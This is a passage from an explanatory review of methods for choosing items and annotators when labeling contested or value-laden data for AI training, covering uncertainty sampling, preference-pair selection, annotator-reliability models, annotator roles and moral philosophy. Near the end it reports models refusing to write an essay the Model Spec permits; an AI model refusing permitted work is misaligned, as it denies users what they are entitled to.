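This is lowest when k is 1, because a label on a new item gives information about both the items and the people. But one label gives almost no information about how people divide on that item. The table assumes a budget of 1,000 labels, an average share of 50 percent, and a standard deviation of 20 points in the share between items.

| Labels per item | Items covered | Standard error of the overall share | Typical error in one item's share |
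|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.2 points | 10 points |

The right number of labels per item depends on what the labels are for. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studied human ratings used to rank systems, and found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Baumler and colleagues found something similar for random selection. On "Dehumanize", random selection needed 1.80 times as many labels as DAAL when it collected one label per comment, and 2.05 times as many when it collected about three. A model can learn from single labels on many similar comments that people disagree about that type of comment.

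Evaluations of disagreement need far more labels per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of raters per item for a reliable statistical test. On the DICES chatbot conversations, the best number by one error measure was 40 when the simulation ignored how the same person rates different items, and 100 when it accounted for this.

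A developer can also vary the number of labels from item to item. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) studied whether one speaker in a news interview was paraphrasing another, using 20 or 21 labels per item. Adding annotators until enough of them agreed, or until the entropy fell below a threshold, worked better than using a fixed number per item. This took an average of about 6.8 labels per item to meet the researchers' targets for accuracy and reliability. On a value question, however, the entropy of an evenly divided item may never fall below the threshold, and the rule would then collect the maximum number of labels for that item. DAAL instead stops when the model's entropy matches the annotators'.

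Totakura and colleagues found that having several workers label the same text tended to work better than seeking the single best worker for it. On film plots, the most successful method collected labels for only about four texts per round and got three right. Another collected labels for about 27 and got 13 right, and its classifier was the worst of the eight tested. But these tasks had reference answers, so combining several labels into one could remove errors. On a value question, combining labels would also remove the minority's answers.

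### Pairs with a moderate gap

For reward models, the developer chooses both the prompts and which two answers to compare. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, look for pairs that differ in informative ways but have no obvious winner. They compare this to chess, where a match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

Their preferred rule, D-opt, comes from the statistics of experimental design. If d lists the differences between two answers in the features the model uses, a batch of pairs has the score

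det( Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ )

The determinant, det, is large when the pairs in the batch differ from one another in many ways. Near-copies add almost nothing because their d is close to zero.

If only one feature matters, the reward gap g is proportional to d, and a pair's information is proportional to g²p(1 − p). The information is zero for a tie and highest at a gap of about 2.4, where 92 percent of annotators would pick the same answer, so the most informative pair is not very contested.

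With many features, an advantage in one can offset a disadvantage in another. Suppose one answer explains how to discipline a pet physically and another refuses to. The two answers differ greatly, but the model may predict that they are equally likely to win. Both factors in the score are then large, so D-opt still selects many of the pairs on which people disagree about values.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-opt and a version of it that accounts for earlier labels ranked answers most accurately. They also gave more stable results than the other rules, including entropy sampling and a rule that picks the largest predicted gap. Existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how the rules would handle human disagreement.

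### Pairs with a large gap

ActiveUltraFeedback, built by Melikidze and colleagues, is designed to find the pairs of answers with the widest gaps in quality. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and an ensemble of reward models estimates a range of plausible scores for each answer. One selection rule, DRTS, draws a random score from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. The other, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap between one answer's highest plausible score and the other's lowest.

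The table compares these rules with random selection and two earlier rules. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The gains are improvements over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Score gap between the two answers | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
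| Least certain comparison | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Wide gaps were much better for fine-tuning a language model directly on the comparisons. The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the reward model's average gains were 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as with random selection in the main experiment. The gains from fine-tuning also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed well above those from random selection.

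This may explain why choosing the largest predicted gap worked well here but not in Shen and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning benefits from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one, while a reward model also has to rank answers that are close. The fine-tuning benchmarks covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, so they probably would not have shown whether a model handled contested questions worse.

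### How often contested pairs reach annotators

Neither paper measured how often its rules select pairs that divide people, but the rates could differ greatly between rules. Suppose 30 answers to a prompt have normally distributed true scores, with a standard deviation of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and two groups differ by 0.4 in log-odds on every pair, as in the earlier example.

| Pair selected | Annotators who prefer the better answer | Gap between the groups |
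|---|---|---|
| The two closest answers | about 50% | 10 points |
| Two answers with a typical random gap | about 76% | 7 points |
| The best and worst answers | about 98% | 0.6 points |

If the predicted scores are accurate, a rule that favors large gaps makes the labels depend much less on which annotators are in the pool. It also leaves the developer with few labels on the choices people disagree about. AERO's filter can have the same effect.

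The scores may not be accurate, though. The models Zhang and colleagues trained were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. With such a model, a rule that favored large gaps could select divided pairs about as often as random selection would. If each pair then got only one label, one annotator's choice would enter the training data as an ordinary win.

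## Choosing who labels as well as what

If a contested item gets only one label, that label depends on which annotator the developer asks. Most selection rules pick the item and leave the annotator to chance. A few methods also pick the annotator, either to learn how different people judge or to find the most reliable annotators, two aims that can conflict on value questions.

### One prediction head per annotator

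In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. A shared language model processes the text, and a small output layer for each annotator, called a head, uses the result to predict that person's label. Each label trains the shared model and the head of the annotator who gave it.

Separate heads allow two measures of entropy. Individual-level entropy is the entropy of one head's prediction, and the loop selects the item-annotator pair with the highest value. Group-level entropy is the entropy of a single prediction that combines the scores of all the heads.

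When two heads make confident but opposite predictions about a joke, each head's entropy is low, but the group-level entropy is high. Sampling by individual-level entropy therefore stops selecting items people disagree on once the model has learned who holds which view, while sampling by group-level entropy keeps selecting them.

Wang and Plank tested both on existing hate speech datasets. One had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labeled by the same six people. The other had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by at least three of 18 annotators.

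The model with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best models with a single output, but its uncertainty, measured by how much the heads' predictions varied, followed annotators' disagreement much more closely. Group-level entropy worked fairly well on both datasets, while individual-level entropy worked well only on the Gab posts. But on the Brexit tweets, random selection was slightly better than group-level entropy at making the model's uncertainty match annotators' disagreement.

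One selection rule chose the items on which the heads' predicted labels varied most. With about 30 percent of the labels, it reached an F1 score of 52.3 for predicting the majority label, compared with 55.8 for training on all the labels.

Only the rules that used individual-level entropy picked particular annotators. For the group-level rules, Wang and Plank asked everyone available about each selected item, because this had worked better in preliminary tests than asking one random person about each of a larger number of items.

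### Picking one annotator for each item

Annotator-Centric Active Learning (ACAL), which van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, introduced, always makes a separate choice of annotator. After a rule has picked an item, either at random or by entropy, another rule picks one person to label it. The researchers compared random choice with three strategies:

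- Label minority finds the label that is rarest so far and asks the available annotator who has given it most often.
- Semantic diversity asks the annotator whose earlier items were least like the new one.
- Representation diversity describes each annotator by the items and labels in their history, then asks the available annotator who is least like the others.

The strategies draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. Here, the worst-off are the annotators whose labels the model predicts least accurately. The tests covered seven tasks from three datasets.

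| Dataset | Tasks | Annotators | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Whether a chatbot's answer is safe | 172 | 73 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Whether a tweet expresses care, loyalty or betrayal | 23 | 4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Ratings for "dehumanize", "respect" and "genocide" | about 8,000 | 3 |

A model can score well against the majority label while poorly predicting the labels of everyone in a minority. To detect this, van der Meer and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with each annotator's own labels. They reported the average result for all annotators and for the 10 percent with the worst results.

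The table shows some of the results for DICES, with randomly chosen items. Higher F1 scores and lower divergences are better.

| Who labels each item | F1, average annotator | F1, worst-off | Divergence from all labels | Divergence from the worst-off | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41.4 | 13.3 | 0.112 | 0.425 | 0.1% |
| One random annotator | 43.2 | 16.7 | 0.100 | 0.453 | 36.8% |
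| One, by semantic diversity | 44.2 | 16.4 | 0.103 | 0.447 | 35.5% |
| One, by representation diversity | 43.1 | 16.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30.0% |

Choosing annotators at random saved as many labels as choosing them carefully and gave similar F1 scores. Most of the benefit on DICES therefore seems to have come from collecting labels one at a time, with little added by choosing the right annotator.

Representation diversity brought the predictions closer to the worst-off annotators but moved them further from the annotators as a whole. This model predicts a single label distribution for everyone, so it can only move toward a minority by moving away from the majority. The strategy also made items look more divisive than they were. Late in training, the labels from randomly chosen annotators had about the right entropy on 64 percent of items, compared with 17 percent for representation diversity.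 A developer checking whether anyone objects to an answer may accept that distortion, but it would mislead one who wants to know how many people object.

ACAL's advantage over ordinary active learning mostly disappeared on the other two datasets. For "care", ACAL saved at most 5.6 percent of the labels, while entropy sampling that collected every label for each selected item saved 12.7 percent. For "dehumanize", both approaches saved at most around 60 percent.

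Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to the small number of annotators per item. The experiments used stored labels, so the only annotators available to a strategy were those who had already labeled the item. If 10 percent of annotators hold a minority view, the chance that an item has at least one of these annotators is 27 percent with three annotators, 34 percent with four, and over 99.9 percent with 73.

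Having few labels per annotator is also a problem. On "dehumanize", the worst-off annotators had an F1 score of zero with every method. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to high disagreement, but the dataset has only about 19 labels per annotator. That leaves about two for the test, and an annotator can easily disagree with the model on both.

Seeking out unusual annotators can also favor careless ones, and van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be too sensitive to noise.

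### Dividing a labeling budget between people

Developers increasingly use language models to predict people's labels, but the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) studies how to allocate limited human input when accuracy varies in this way. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for preference data, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA).

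In this setting, a language model reads a profile of each person and predicts which of two answers that person would prefer. The developer buys real labels for some comparisons, using WAPA to choose whose predictions to replace, and trains on the predictions for the rest.

It starts by measuring how well the training data represents each person. If person i has M comparisons, and p is the predicted chance that they prefer answer A, then

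utility of i = 1 − (1/M) × Σ expected (p − y)²

The sum runs over the comparisons that still have predicted labels, and y is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. Replacing a comparison's predicted label with a real one reduces its error to zero. Utility here measures the accuracy of the data about a person, not how much that person benefits from the finished model.

WAPA then combines everyone's utility into a single welfare score:

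welfare = Σ wᵢ × (utility of i + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The inequality parameter ρ determines how much extra weight poorly represented people get. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average matters. Lower values favor people with low utility, and at ρ = 0 the formula uses a logarithm instead. With ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.77 counts about 26 percent more than the same improvement for someone with a utility of 0.82.

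The priority parameter γ raises the weights wᵢ of the Target group, Ding and colleagues' term for a group the developer chooses. At γ = 2, each member counts twice as much as anyone else with the same utility. But if ρ is low enough, the weights stop mattering, and the best allocation is the one that does most for the worst-represented person.

The real labels are unknown before the developer buys them, so WAPA estimates how useful each would be.

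1. Three larger language models also predict the person's choice. Their average prediction is μ.
2. The expected error of the original prediction is s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².
3. WAPA selects the comparison whose label would raise welfare most. The increase is approximately (s/M) × wᵢ × (utility of i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).
4. It updates that person's estimated utility and repeats step 3 until the budget runs out.

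Ding and colleagues prove that repeatedly choosing the best next step leads to the best overall result here, although it does not in every problem. The result holds because each label raises only one person's utility, and each further label for that person adds no more welfare than the previous one. The proof applies to estimated welfare, so the actual result still depends on how well the larger models predict people's choices.

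WAPA's score s can differ sharply from entropy.

| Original prediction | Larger models' average | Entropy (bits) | WAPA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Entropy sampling would select the comparison in the middle row, where the original model is unsure. WAPA would select the one in the last row, where the original model is confident but the larger models predict the opposite answer. The difference matters for value questions because language models are often confident about questions on which people disagree.

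### How much WAPA recovered

Ding and colleagues trained language models on four collections of 67 to 77 invented people, called personas, with just over 600 comparisons for each. WAPA requested real labels for 20 percent of the comparisons. The researchers set γ to 2 and ρ to −5, and the Target group was a random 10 percent of the personas.

They then measured how well each trained model predicted the personas' preferences on new comparisons. In the table, 0 percent corresponds to training only on predicted labels and 100 percent to training only on real ones. The ranges cover all four collections, including tests on personas not in the training data.

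| How the 20 percent were selected | Share of the average gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Entropy, with the same welfare weights | 40–49% |
| BAL-PM, which combines epistemic uncertainty with variety in the prompts | 50–59% |
| WAPA | 75–86% |

WAPA led BAL-PM by only 0.30 to 0.52 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the whole gap was small, roughly one to two points.

The "human" preferences used in policy training were also synthetic, since a language model labeled the comparisons on behalf of the invented personas. These choices may have been easier for the larger models to predict than real people's choices would be.

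Ding and colleagues tested the selection step, but not the training, on survey answers from 3,130 people in the United States. With equal weights and ρ = 1, WAPA's average utility was about 3.5 points higher than the best alternative's in each of four regions. Before any selection, the original model's predictions scored 42 to 44 points. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 60 to 67, so the model was often confidently wrong. This is probably also why entropy sampling did no better than random selection in this test.

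The welfare parameters affected the data far more than they affected the trained models. With ρ = 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 sent more than a third of the real labels to the Target group and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points. But when Ding and colleagues trained models with four settings of the parameters, no utility measure for the training personas varied by more than 0.13 points. This may be because the Target group was chosen at random, so its members shared no particular outlook. A group with distinctive values might have changed the models more.

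In a small further test, 13 people ranked answers from several of the trained models by how well each answer suited a written profile, not by whether they liked it themselves. On average, they ranked WAPA's answers about level with those of a model trained on all the real labels, and above those from entropy sampling.

### When consistent dissent looks like unreliability

Some other methods choose annotators by their reliability. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, add a parameter β for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula:

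P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. The system weighs what it could learn from each annotator against the cost of asking them. This approach makes sense when annotators differ mainly in skill or care.

However, the formula has a single reward function for everyone, so *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes choosing the less valuable item as a mistake. Freedman and colleagues state that they assume shared values and that differences in values are outside the scope of their work. If a developer uses the method on value questions anyway, someone with different values will get a low β.

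Suppose three annotators each judge 80 ordinary comparisons and 20 value questions. In every pair, one answer's shared reward is one point higher than the other's. The percentages show how often each annotator picks the higher-reward answer.

| Annotator | Ordinary comparisons | Value questions | Overall | Estimated β | β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with majority values | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 4.83 |
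| Careless | 74% | 74% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Careful, with minority values | 90% | 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The careful dissenter gets the same score as the careless annotator. Having annotators label the same items twice would distinguish the two, because each careful annotator would repeat their answer 82 percent of the time and the careless one 62 percent.

A low β also means the system asks the dissenter less often. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together, using a measure of information proportional to β²p(1 − p). Uncertainty sampling prefers pairs that are close to a tie, where p is near 0.5 for everyone and only β² differs between annotators. On these pairs, an answer from the careful annotator with majority values counts as 4.4 times as informative as one from the dissenter.

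The effect can reinforce itself. As the dissenter supplies fewer labels, the estimated reward moves closer to the majority's view. The dissenter's answers then fit it even less well, so their β falls further.

Liu and colleagues prove that the annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative. If one answer is clearly better, a very reliable annotator will almost certainly choose it, so their label adds little information. Information is highest at a β of about 2.4 when the reward gap is one point, but at about 24 when the gap is 0.1. On near-ties, the rule therefore still selects whoever agrees most with the shared reward.

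The method also allows β to vary by topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers better than medical ones. This could make matters worse for the dissenter, whose β would rise to 2.20 on ordinary comparisons but would fit best at −2.20 on value questions. If the method requires β to be at least zero, the estimate for value questions becomes zero, and the dissenter's answers to them count as uninformative. If it allows negative values, the dissenter counts as highly informative on those questions, but choosing A raises the score of B.

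In a test on PRISM, Liu and colleagues estimated β for 14 groups of annotators across 22 topics. The stored answers their reward model picked had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when the training comparisons and annotators were chosen at random. An average over all participants wouldn't show whether a group with unusual values had lost influence.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) avoids part of the problem by estimating a separate correct label for each group. It then estimates an annotator's competence from how often they give their own group's label. In simulations with a 20 percent minority, these competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct label for everyone.

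On real data, this approach improved predictions of how people rate a text's politeness, but not its offensiveness. The problem also remains within each group, where someone who consistently disagrees with the other members still looks unreliable.

### What annotator selection requires

All of these methods need a record of who gave each label, even if only an ID number. Many also need the same people to be available again. For example, a separate head for each annotator is only useful if that person stays long enough to train it. Wang and Plank leave open whether the model's uncertainty would match disagreement in a different pool of annotators.

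Methods that work with groups need enough people in each group. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover a minority's view with 92 percent accuracy when the minority was 30 percent of annotators. When it was 10 percent, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels. In both cases, each item needed an average of about 1.5 labels from the minority. A developer could save money by recruiting members of a small group directly instead of collecting more labels from everyone.

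The number of people needed also grows quickly as groups become more specific. If 25 people are sampled from a group, the estimated share of the group that would say "yes" has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Three age groups and four racial groups make 12 combinations, which would take 300 people at 25 each. Dividing each combination into men and women would take 600.

The developer also has to decide which groups count. Age, gender and race are easy to record, but they predict individual labels poorly, and attitudes to the topic can matter more. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label instead. This would avoid asking for personal details, but it requires enough earlier labels from each person to reveal a pattern, and careless annotators could end up in their own group.

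Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group below a minimum standard even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. They also prove that, for groups that don't overlap, some set of weights meets every minimum whenever the budget allows it. To use such a budget rule, the developer still has to choose the groups and set the minimums.

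## What contested labels are for

A developer who sets minimums for different groups assumes that those groups' labels should count, and should be able to explain why. Published work rarely gives a reason. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 79 percent of the papers it covers neither define nor describe what they mean by "values". The reason for counting a group's labels determines whether a contested item needs a correction, more evidence or a decision, so it matters for selection.

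### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the extension role, annotators try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early project of this kind, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

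In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community believes, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne places a 2022 Anthropic project in this role because its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

In the authority role, annotators' answers count because of who the annotators are, so the designers have a reason to follow the answers even if they think the answers are wrong. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions: the annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers must agree to be bound by their answers. One of Coyne's examples is the jury system that Gordon and colleagues built, but it barely meets the second condition because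 a moderator can redraw the jury.

Some of these roles conflict. If designers drop annotators who disagree with them, the remaining annotators no longer have the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority combine more easily, as they do in a jury. Coyne also warns that a developer may claim to defer to annotators while still overruling them, which makes the developer look less responsible for the result than it is.

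### What each role implies for selection

Coyne works out what each role requires of recruitment, instructions, quality checks and aggregation. The last column of the table extends the same reasoning to the acquisition function.

| Role of the annotators | Who should label | Is disagreement error? | What to do with a contested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Yes | Ask the designers, then apply their answer to similar items |
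| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, someone is wrong | Buy more labels, or better-informed ones, while they could change the answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | No, apart from slips | Buy labels until the split is clear, then stop |
| Authority | A representative sample whose decision the designers will follow | No | Hold a vote or a deliberation and apply the decision |

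Suppose 110 annotators vote 60 to 50 to let a chatbot explain how to physically discipline a pet. In the extension role, the vote doesn't settle the question, because the designers can give their own answer.

If the votes are evidence about a fact, the result could be nearly conclusive. Suppose annotators judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. Each vote in the winning margin then multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, a ten-vote margin for "yes" raises the odds that "yes" is correct to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 percent.

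If the same votes are treated as evidence about a community's views, they show roughly 55 percent in favor, with a standard error of about 5 points, so it's unclear which side has the majority. If the annotators have the authority to decide, "yes" wins, and the remaining question is whether the 50 people who lost have good reason to accept the result.

Uncertainty sampling is best suited to labels used for extension or as evidence about facts, because both uses assume that there is an answer to find. It is poorly suited to labels used as authority, because the acquisition function that picks the items also determines which questions annotators get to decide. In the earlier example, annotators would probably never vote on the comments that mocked 5 percent of the population.

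Coyne recommends separate labeling projects for different qualities, since one answer can raise several kinds of question. The designers should mostly judge tone, the community should judge offensiveness, and people with medical knowledge should judge medical accuracy. The acquisition function would then need a separate uncertainty score for each quality. Otherwise, a pair of answers could look contested only because one is more accurate and the other is more pleasant to read.

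### When a majority is evidence

Coyne calls the choice between the roles "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. If moral judgments can be true, many people's labels may be better evidence than one person's.

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied juries that decide by majority vote. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, larger juries are more reliable. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

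| Each rater's accuracy | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, independent | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40%, independent | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% on average, with a shared bias | 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

In the last row, each rater is right 90 percent of the time on 62.5 percent of the questions but only 10 percent of the time on the rest, where they all share a blind spot, so ten extra raters improve accuracy very little.

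The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this problem is common. Even people who never talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. The make-up of the pool therefore matters even if moral questions have true answers. Annotators from one group are more likely to share blind spots, and adding people with different experience could make the majority more accurate. Coyne similarly argues that people in different situations notice different harms, so a pool meant to find facts about harm needs variety more than exact proportions.

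Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. An annotator who answers most questions correctly may still get most of the confusing ones wrong, and uncertainty sampling selects confusing ones. Totakura and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, matched the reference labels less often on texts selected by entropy. If accuracy on a yes/no question falls below 50 percent, every additional label makes a wrong majority more likely.

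A developer can't tell from the votes alone when this has happened. A 55-to-45 split for "yes" would result if the answer was "yes" and raters were right 55 percent of the time, but also if the answer was "no" and they were right 45 percent of the time. The 98 percent in the pet example depended on knowing in advance that annotators were right more often than wrong. A developer can check this against reference answers for topic labels, but for moral questions the only available check may be other people's moral judgments.

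### Whether there is anything to be right about

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments are attempts to report facts and that some of them succeed. On this view, two annotators who disagree about whether an answer is morally wrong can't both be correct.

Disagreement alone does not refute moral realism. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of slavery, which the ancient Greeks thought was permissible and we think is wrong. To conclude from this disagreement that there is no truth about slavery, one would also have to assume that neither side is mistaken, and a realist has no reason to grant that.

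Realists can also explain much of the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), they point to self-interest, prejudice, too little reflection and disputes about ordinary facts. For example, people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. A developer can test for factual disputes by giving annotators the same background information and asking them again. If the split over disciplining pets shrinks after everyone has read about how punishment affects animals, part of the disagreement was factual.

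The best-known argument on the other side is the philosopher J. L. Mackie's. Mackie thought that ways of life explain why moral codes differ between societies better than faulty perception of moral facts does. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. The encyclopedia's entry points out that moral facts could exist even if this explanation is right. The argument is stronger if ways of life can also explain why people agree, because then nothing is left for moral facts to explain.

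Opponents of realism also argue that some disagreements would remain even if everyone were well informed and reasoned carefully. A possible example comes from research finding that white Americans in the South are more accepting of violent responses to insults than those in the North. Psychologists trace the difference to the herding economies where many Southern settlers' ancestors lived, in which a reputation for retaliation deterred cattle thieves. The philosophers who cite this research call their conclusion tentative because more reflection might still lead the two groups to agree.

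Non-cognitivism is one of several alternatives to realism that have different consequences for labels. Non-cognitivists think a moral judgment is an attitude, such as a desire, so people disagree when their desires can't all be satisfied. On a simple version of this view, the label distribution may be all there is to learn. If 55 percent of annotators answer "yes", a model that predicts 55 percent has missed nothing, and how to turn that figure into one rule for everybody is a question of fairness.

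Relativists think that moral judgments can be true, but only relative to a person's or group's standards. An annotator can then make a mistake by misapplying their own group's standards, which fits Ivey and colleagues' approach of estimating a separate correct label for each group. A common objection is that crude versions of relativism can't explain real disputes, because if "wrong" just means "wrong by my standards", two people who give opposite labels may both be right.

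The dispute may affect a model's predictions less than its behavior. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. She applies this to hotly contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. A realist who accepts the argument has reason to want a model to be uncertain about a question on which people are evenly divided, and a non-cognitivist would want the same prediction for a different reason.

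Metaethics also doesn't settle which role annotators should have. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot states the answer or declines. When a question has no true answer, annotators could still have either role, extension or authority. A company has some claim to decide how its own product responds, and the public has a stronger claim when the decision affects political debate.

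### Following a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should either invite annotators' opinions (the descriptive approach) or tell them to apply a written rule (the prescriptive approach). Descriptive labels work like survey responses, while developers can use prescriptive labels to train a model to apply one policy consistently.

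In a test of the difference, 60 annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and all judged the same 200 tweets. Kappa, like alpha, measures agreement beyond chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

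The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. A short definition removed none of it, and annotators who had only the definition tended to disagree about the same tweets as annotators who gave their personal opinions.

Many preference projects resemble the last row. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", criteria that don't make clear whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. The developer may think annotators are applying a rule when most are giving opinions. The resulting labels are not a proper survey of those opinions, and they don't reflect a consistent policy.

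When annotators have detailed rules, uncertainty sampling has a clear use. Röttger and colleagues regard disagreement under a rule as a "call to action", because either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate. Developers could more easily tell which problem they had if annotators recorded the guideline they relied on for each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this and notes that annotators don't normally do so.

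Rules do not remove the problem of the pool's composition, however, because somebody has to write them. In the earlier example, 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would accept a contested comment. Suppose a committee of five votes on a rule for such comments. If three members are drawn at random from A and two from B, the committee votes to accept the comments about 72 percent of the time. If two are drawn from A and three from B, it accepts them about 49 percent of the time.

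If annotators from both groups then follow the rule 95 percent of the time, the make-up of the annotator pool no longer affects the labels on these comments. But replacing one committee member changes the expected share of "yes" labels by about 20 percentage points. Without a rule, replacing a fifth of all annotators changed it by 10 points.

A written rule at least makes the choice visible, so people can object to it. The standards behind thousands of individual opinions are much harder to see. Röttger and colleagues still recommend a diverse group of annotators, because annotators fill the gaps in any rule with their own judgment.

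### Using disagreement to find gaps in the rules

AI companies write rules of this kind for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for flaws in the Model Spec.

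One study used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered each request. Another model then scored how strongly each answer favored or opposed each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. This method is related to the ensemble methods in active learning, but here the uncertain items lead to a revision of the rules instead of more labels.

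Three judge models checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. If five quite different answers all fail, possibly no answer can satisfy the rules. All five answers failed on 1.1 percent of random requests and 5.1 percent of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7 percent in the group of requests with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent in the group with the most. Some of the failures involved a real conflict, for example between assuming that a user has good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

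Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one answer complied about 90 percent of the time, so most disagreement did not reveal a contradiction. It could still show that a rule was too vague. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, yet the judges found every answer compliant.

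The method also misses cases where models agree. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the range of opinion. As with uncertainty sampling, a developer would need some randomly chosen requests to find such problems.

The judges often read the rules differently. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42, below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached with detailed guidelines. The tasks and judges are too different for a direct comparison, but rules may well produce less agreement on requests chosen for being difficult. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out established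 theories violated the rule on accuracy.

Training a model may take hundreds of labels on similar comments, but a committee writing rules needs only one or two good examples of each problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues therefore chose requests that were as different from one another as possible, giving extra weight to those that caused more disagreement.

### Asking the public

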